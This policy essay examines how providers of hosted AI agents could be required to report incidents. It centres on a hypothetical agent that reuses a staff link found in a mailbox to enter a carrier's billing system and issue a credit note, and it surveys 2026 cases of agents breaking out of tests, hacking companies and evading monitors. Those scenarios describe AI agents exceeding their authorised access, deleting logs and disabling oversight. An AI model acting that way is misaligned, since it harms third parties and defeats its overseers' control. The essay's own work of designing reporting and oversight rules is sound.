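The carrier has an intruder in its billing system and doesn't know it, although nobody was hurt, the sum is trivial, and the customer may even be pleased with the result.

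### Should small providers have to report?

The provider in this example has the trace, so it is the only company that can explain the credit note. Neither House bill would require it to report. The FRONTIER Act covers companies that train very large models. The AI Incident Reporting Act also covers a company that substantially modifies a model, for instance by training it further, if the change brings the model over the Commerce Department's threshold. Giving a rented model instructions and tools would not normally bring it over that threshold.

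The AI Agent Accountability Act, a bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy, would let victims sue the operators of agents as well as developers over hacking incidents, according to Crowell & Moring. Without a duty to notify them, however, victims may never find out whom to sue.

States could fill the gap even if the FRONTIER Act passed in its original form. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office (2026) explains that the bill would stop states from imposing new incident reporting obligations on AI developers, but would let states regulate how deployers and users employ AI. A state law for companies that only host agents would therefore probably be allowed.

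The main objection to covering small providers is cost, since a 40-person firm has no department that deals with regulators. But a short first notice need not cost much. American bank regulators put the cost of the notice they require at no more than $600, so a provider with four reportable incidents a year would spend at most $2,400. It would also have to investigate each incident, but it needs to do most of that work anyway to stop the agent from repeating the act.

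Fines are a greater danger to small providers than paperwork. If a penalty of $1 million a day applied to the 40-person firm, a report three weeks late could cost it $21 million. A limit of 3% of turnover, as in the EU, would cap the fine for a firm with a turnover of €4 million at €120,000, which is enough to matter but probably not enough to close the firm.

Small providers could instead report only to the model's developer, which would then inform the authority. This would spare them from dealing with regulators, but the developer would control what the authority learns about its own model's faults. It would be safer to let the provider file one report that goes to the authority and the developer at the same time.

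### Harm, unauthorised access or surprise?

Harm is the narrowest of the possible triggers. It keeps the number of reports low, and everyone agrees that serious harm should count. But most of the 2026 incidents caused little measurable damage. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) finds that no escape by an AI agent has so far clearly met the definition in the state laws. A harm trigger would also miss the carrier's case unless the law set the threshold below €180.

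The other extreme is to require reports of surprising behaviour. The AI Incident Reporting Act comes close to this. It covers behaviour "expressing that the model is attempting to evade human oversight", to get round safeguards or to obtain unauthorised access, even if the attempt fails. That wording would have covered the message board that OpenAI's staff noticed in May.

Requiring a report of every attempt to get round a safeguard would be difficult because there could be so many. Anthropic's monitors flag about 100,000 internal transcripts a week. If only one in a hundred of these showed such an attempt, Anthropic alone would owe 1,000 reports a week. Companies would also have to decide what counts as an attempt, since refused tool calls often have innocent causes.

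Unauthorised access is easier to establish because a trace records which system an agent entered, which credentials it used and what it changed. It does not depend on the agent's purpose or the size of the loss. Lawmakers would still need to define it so that a provider could not treat a working link or password as authorisation. The definition could include access with any credential that its owner did not issue for the customer's use.

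The definition should require only that the access occurred, without the proof of intent used in criminal law. Fischer and Presta note that the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act requires proof that someone intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation. In the carrier's case, neither the customer nor the provider intended the access, and a court is unlikely to ask what the agent intended.

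A workable trigger for hosted agents would require a report when an agent accesses or changes someone else's system or data without permission, interferes with the provider's controls or logs, or causes a loss above a set amount. A trigger limited to unauthorized access would miss some serious events. An agent that deletes its own logs or switches off its monitor may never leave the provider's systems, but the provider could then no longer tell what else it did. An agent can also cause large losses through systems it is allowed to use, for example by paying 2,000 suppliers twice.

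The FRONTIER Act's "loss of control" might cover some of this, but the bill's definitions do not explain the term. It could mean that an agent has left the environment meant to contain it, or only that the developer can no longer stop the agent. The attack on Hugging Face would meet the first definition but might not meet the second, because OpenAI could have switched off the agents at any time. Senator Maria Cantwell's policy framework, which Crowell & Moring summarise, uses a similar phrase, "loss of control over autonomous agents".

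Arnold and Llerena object that the state laws demand the results of an investigation before it has begun. Their objection supports a reporting duty that covers more events but requires less analysis of each at the outset. In the carrier's case, the provider would report that an agent had used a staff link and issued a credit note, without having to decide whether the agent was deceptive, confused or merely persistent.

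Brief reports can also leave out too much, which is Arnold and Llerena's other complaint about California's law. The FRONTIER Act has a similar weakness. It requires only the date, the reason the event qualifies and whether it involved internal use, unless the Commerce Department adds more by regulation. A short first notice makes sense only if the authority can then obtain the details.

### Should near misses count?

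If the carrier's link had expired, the agent's attempt to break in would have failed by luck, whereas if the provider's own permission check had blocked the link, the control would have worked as designed.

The AI Incident Reporting Act makes this distinction. It covers events that were reasonably likely to occur and would have posed a serious risk, but were prevented "only because of circumstances unrelated to the safeguards" of the developer, such as chance or a third party's conduct. The carrier's €180 would fall far below the bill's threshold of a serious risk to national security or public safety, but a law on hosted agents could apply the same test to smaller risks.

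The test also partly answers the objection that authorities would receive more reports than they could handle. Suppose 100 providers each have five intrusions a year, with 300 near misses for every intrusion, the upper estimate from other sectors. The authority would receive 500 reports of intrusions and 150,000 of near misses. At ten minutes each, the near misses would take 25,000 hours to read. If the providers' own controls stopped 49 of every 50 near misses, and only the rest had to be reported, the number would fall to 3,000 and the reading time to 500 hours.

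Blocked attempts are still worth reporting, because a sudden rise may indicate a fault in a new model. Providers could report them as quarterly totals by type. If agents' attempts to use credentials they had found tripled at ten providers after the same model update, an authority could see from the totals, without reading any traces, that the update needed investigating.

Some developers would prefer near-miss reporting to be voluntary, as it usually is in aviation. Representative Deborah Ross's AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act would take that approach to flaws in AI systems. Voluntary reports may be more candid, but close competitors have reason to wait for others to report first. A limited duty to report failed intrusions, combined with a voluntary channel for everything else, would depend less on companies' willingness to report.

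### Incidents that begin in tests

A broad exemption for tests would exclude the cases that led governments to act, because most of the documented incidents of 2026 began in tests. The argument for an exemption is that developers deliberately provoke bad behaviour to learn about it, and they might test less if they had to report every simulated break-in.

The proposals differ on whether incidents during testing must be reported. The AI Kill Switch Act would require reports to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days, but only for incidents outside structured testing, according to Broadband Breakfast. The FRONTIER Act's exemption for evaluations covers only deception of the developer, so loss of control during a test would still have to be reported.

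Moran's bill has the most detailed exemption for attempts to evade control. It applies only if the developer designed the evaluation to elicit the behaviour, the evaluation was the sole cause, the model was not in production, and the behaviour does not indicate how the model would act in ordinary use. OpenAI would have struggled to meet all these conditions in the Hugging Face case. Its test was meant to elicit attacks on practice targets, not on a real company, and one of the models involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, was already on sale. Finding out whether a model would do the same in ordinary use takes investigation, so a developer might rely on the exemption before it knew the answer.

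A simpler rule, similar to the one for nuclear plants, would exempt anything an agent does inside the systems that the tester has set aside, however alarming. The usual duty would apply once the agent reaches a system whose owner did not agree to take part. No one would have to judge whether the agent's conduct was typical, but the tester would have to define the test's boundary in writing beforehand.

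When an outside organisation tests a provider's model, both should have a duty to report incidents, and a report from either should satisfy it. According to Fischer and Presta, Google's Gemini hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test, and Google told the public only after nearly two months, when *The Wall Street Journal* asked about it. The laboratory probably held the logs, while Google knew the model. If a law gave the duty to only one of them, each might expect the other to report.

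### When should the clock start?

In the carrier's case, a 72-hour reporting deadline would fall at 02:41 on Friday if the period began with the alert, but at 17:00 the following Monday if it began when the customer confirmed that the access was unauthorised. The later deadline is more than six days after the agent first entered the billing system. The period could also begin when a competent reviewer would have recognised the problem. That was probably at 02:50 on Tuesday, when the night engineer dismissed the alert, because the trace already showed where the agent found the link.

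Starting the reporting period at the alert gives it a precise start time, but would burden providers with false alerts. The provider in the earlier example, which handles 1,000,000 sessions a day, receives about 1,000 false alerts daily. It would have about 3,000 reporting periods running at any time, unless staff had already dismissed the alerts. The easiest way to reduce that number would be to raise the alert threshold, but the provider would then miss more real incidents.

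Starting the reporting clock when a provider confirms an incident avoids false reports but gives the provider a reason to delay. It can postpone confirmation by assigning the case to a busy team or asking for another legal opinion. Delay can also happen without bad faith, as OpenAI's experience in Australia shows. According to Fischer and Presta, the company waited about a month after discovering the Medicare breach to tell the government, and later admitted it should have shared preliminary findings instead of finishing its investigation first.

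The two House bills use different tests for when the reporting period begins. Under Moran's bill, the seven days begin when a developer "knows, or reasonably believes" that a reportable event has occurred, so someone at the company apparently has to form that belief. Under the FRONTIER Act, the 72 hours begin when the developer "learns facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief", which seems to depend on the facts available to the company, whatever its staff concluded from them. If both bills covered the provider in the carrier's case, the FRONTIER Act's period would probably begin on Tuesday and Moran's on Friday.

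The FRONTIER Act's wording could have led to a much earlier report in the Hugging Face case. OpenAI's responders knew by 27 June that agents were using an internal service to reach other systems. If that counted as a loss of control, the report would have been due on 30 June, 11 days before agents ran their first command on Hugging Face's servers. The report would have gone to the Commerce Department. Officials there would not yet have known whom to warn, but they could have asked why the run was continuing.

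A standard based on what a competent provider would have known is also vulnerable to hindsight. An investigator who knows that the link led to a break-in will find the clue in the trace more obvious than it was at 02:50 among dozens of other alerts. A law could reduce this risk by counting only facts that the provider's staff or monitors had already identified, and by allowing a fixed period, such as 24 hours, to review an alert about an outside system. If the provider had not resolved the alert by then, the reporting period would start anyway. In the carrier's case, the early dismissal would not help the provider, because the alert and the trace together already showed the problem.

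### Would a duty discourage providers from searching their logs?

A reporting duty with large fines could strengthen the advantage already held by providers that don't look for incidents. Anthropic disclosed three incidents after reviewing its past tests, while a company that had not done such a review would have had nothing to disclose and might have appeared safer.

The law can make ignorance less attractive by also requiring providers to keep traces and check for unauthorised outside access. A provider that never looks would then breach that requirement. An authority could verify compliance by asking for the results of planted attacks, without waiting for a real incident.

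Lawmakers can also protect providers that come forward. They could waive any penalty for lateness if a provider finds an old incident through its own search and reports it within a set time. Moran's bill would go further by barring courts from admitting a report as evidence against the developer that filed it, and barring any government from using the information to regulate the developer or bring an enforcement action against it. An authority could still use the report to respond to a danger or to enforce the reporting duty.

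This protection in the bill might prevent a regulator from relying on reports to order a change, even if they revealed that one developer's agents repeatedly used found passwords. The protection matters less to victims than it first appears, because it covers only reports and material created solely to prepare them. A trace exists for other reasons, so a carrier that obtained it could still use it in court.

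Australia has to reconcile legal protection for companies that report incidents with possible criminal liability. Recommendation 8 is that officials consider an offence for developers that fail to take reasonable steps to prevent their models from causing harm. A company that might face prosecution has good reason to consult its lawyers before reporting anything. Australian law already limits the use of ransomware payment reports against the companies that file them, and recommendation 4 is for similar protection for AI incident reports. A parliamentary committee also recommended such protection, but Piper Alderman notes that the government did not mention it when announcing its planned law.

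Toby Walsh, an AI researcher quoted by Bot Mutiny, argues that it is almost impossible to fine the largest companies enough and wants their leaders to be criminally liable. Personal liability may be justified for executives who conceal an incident. For a late or incomplete report, it would probably make companies' lawyers more cautious without producing earlier warnings.

### Who should receive the report?

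Neither House bill would require anyone to tell the carrier. Both would require reports to go to the Commerce Department, and the FRONTIER Act would also require them to go to law enforcement if people are in imminent danger. The department might warn the carrier, but a report sent at the end of a 72-hour period would have come too late to stop the agent from using the carrier's link again on Wednesday night, about two days after the first access.

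Australia's plan to require notice to the government would have warned the victim in the Medicare case because the government was both the authority and the victim. If the victim were a private company, notifying the government would not by itself warn the company.

A law for hosted agents therefore needs a separate duty to warn affected third parties, with a shorter deadline than the one for reporting to the authority. The law could require providers to send the warning without delay, and within 24 hours at most. The authority can be told later because its main tasks are to look for the same fault elsewhere and check that the provider has dealt with it. A provider that cannot identify the affected organisation could ask the authority or a national cyber response team for help.

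### What should a report on an agent contain?

A form designed for data breaches would cover how many records were involved and whether they included personal data. In the carrier's case, it would collect information about 60 business accounts but very little about why an agent entered them. Pustozerova and colleagues, whose list of evidence for investigators appeared earlier, want details specific to agents. These fall under five headings, most of which need one entry for the agent's design and another for what happened.

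| Heading | How the provider designed it | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | The agent may save notes on suppliers and disputes | It saved the staff link on Tuesday and used it again on Wednesday |
| Autonomy | Payments need approval above €500; there is no rule on credit notes | It issued the credit note without asking anyone |
| Tools | Mailbox, accounting software, bank and web browser | It read the link in the mailbox and opened it in the browser |
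| Delegation | Helpers receive the same rights as their parent | One helper opened most of the 60 accounts |
| Trajectory | Expected steps: compare invoices, then email the carrier | Mailbox, staff link, billing system, other accounts, credit note, memory |

The table shows two faults that a summary would omit. The approval rule covered money going out but not credits coming in. The memory entry would have sent the agent back whenever a freight dispute arose, so deleting it is as urgent as cancelling the link.

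*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) starts instead from the causes of incidents, which it divides into system factors, such as training data and design; contextual factors, such as a malicious instruction in a document; and cognitive factors, such as a misunderstanding of the user's request. To find out which factors applied, an investigator needs activity logs, documentation of the system and access to it, and information about the agent's tools.

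In the carrier's case, the missing approval rule is a system factor. A habit of getting around obstacles that the model acquired in training may be another, and only the developer could investigate it. The staff link in the customer's mailbox is a contextual factor, and the carrier can prevent a recurrence by requiring a login in addition to the link. The cognitive factor is that the agent apparently took an instruction to resolve the charge as permission to issue the credit itself. Its reasoning text may support this explanation, but such text is not always a reliable account of why a model acted.

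The two approaches work well together because the five headings help the provider record the event before evidence disappears, and the three kinds of cause help it decide what to change and who has to change it. A provider could complete most of the table within 72 hours, but it might need weeks and the developer's help to identify the causes. Asking for the causes in the first report would delay the warning.

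Ezell and colleagues also separate what a report should include from what companies should keep and give investigators on request. This makes a brief first notice more useful, because the authority can request the trace later. The FRONTIER Act contains no such arrangement for incidents. Moran's bill lets the Commerce Department demand records to check compliance and requires further reports as new facts emerge, but it does not specifically require developers to preserve traces. A law for hosted agents could divide the information as follows.

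| Stage | Recipient | Contents in the carrier's case |
|---|---|---|
| Within 24 hours | Carrier | The link, the times of access, the credit note, and whether the agent can still get in |
| Within 72 hours | Authority and developer | The provider, the model, the affected systems, a short account under the five headings, and the steps taken so far |
| Within 30 days | Authority and developer | Probable causes, other sessions with the same fault, corrections, and what remains unknown |
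| On request | Investigator | The full trace, memory entries, permissions, and the instructions given to the agent |

From the first alert until the authority closed the case, the provider would have to preserve the material in the last row. That is a modest burden for one session, but for an incident involving 1,200 agents, the authority might accept traces from a sample of the agents, plus all tool calls that reached outside systems.

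### Could the reports themselves help attackers?

A detailed report may describe a weakness that nobody has fixed yet. If the authority's files leaked on Friday evening, a criminal could enter the carrier's billing system before anyone cancelled the link. A collection of such reports from hundreds of providers would be an attractive target.

Lawmakers can reduce this risk by limiting the details in the first report to the authority. The authority needs to know early that an agent used a staff link, for example, but it does not need the link itself. The provider should send technical details first to whoever can fix the weakness, as OpenAI did when it reported the flaw in Artifactory to JFrog. The provider can include those details in its later report to the authority, once the weakness is fixed.

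The number of recipients also matters. Moran's bill would exempt reports from public disclosure laws but require the Commerce Department to inform ten congressional leaders and committee chairs within 48 hours of a report on an imminent or ongoing risk. The FRONTIER Act would limit access within the department to staff who need the information, but any state attorney general could opt in to receive the reports. If all 50 did so, a leak from any one of more than 50 offices could expose an unrepaired flaw. The attorneys general could instead receive a summary at once and the technical details only after the repair.

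Secrecy should not last indefinitely, because other providers may have the same fault. In the carrier's case, the authority could warn them within days that agents may save and reuse staff links found in customers' mailboxes. The warning would let them search their own agents' memories, and it would not reveal the carrier's name or the address of its billing system.
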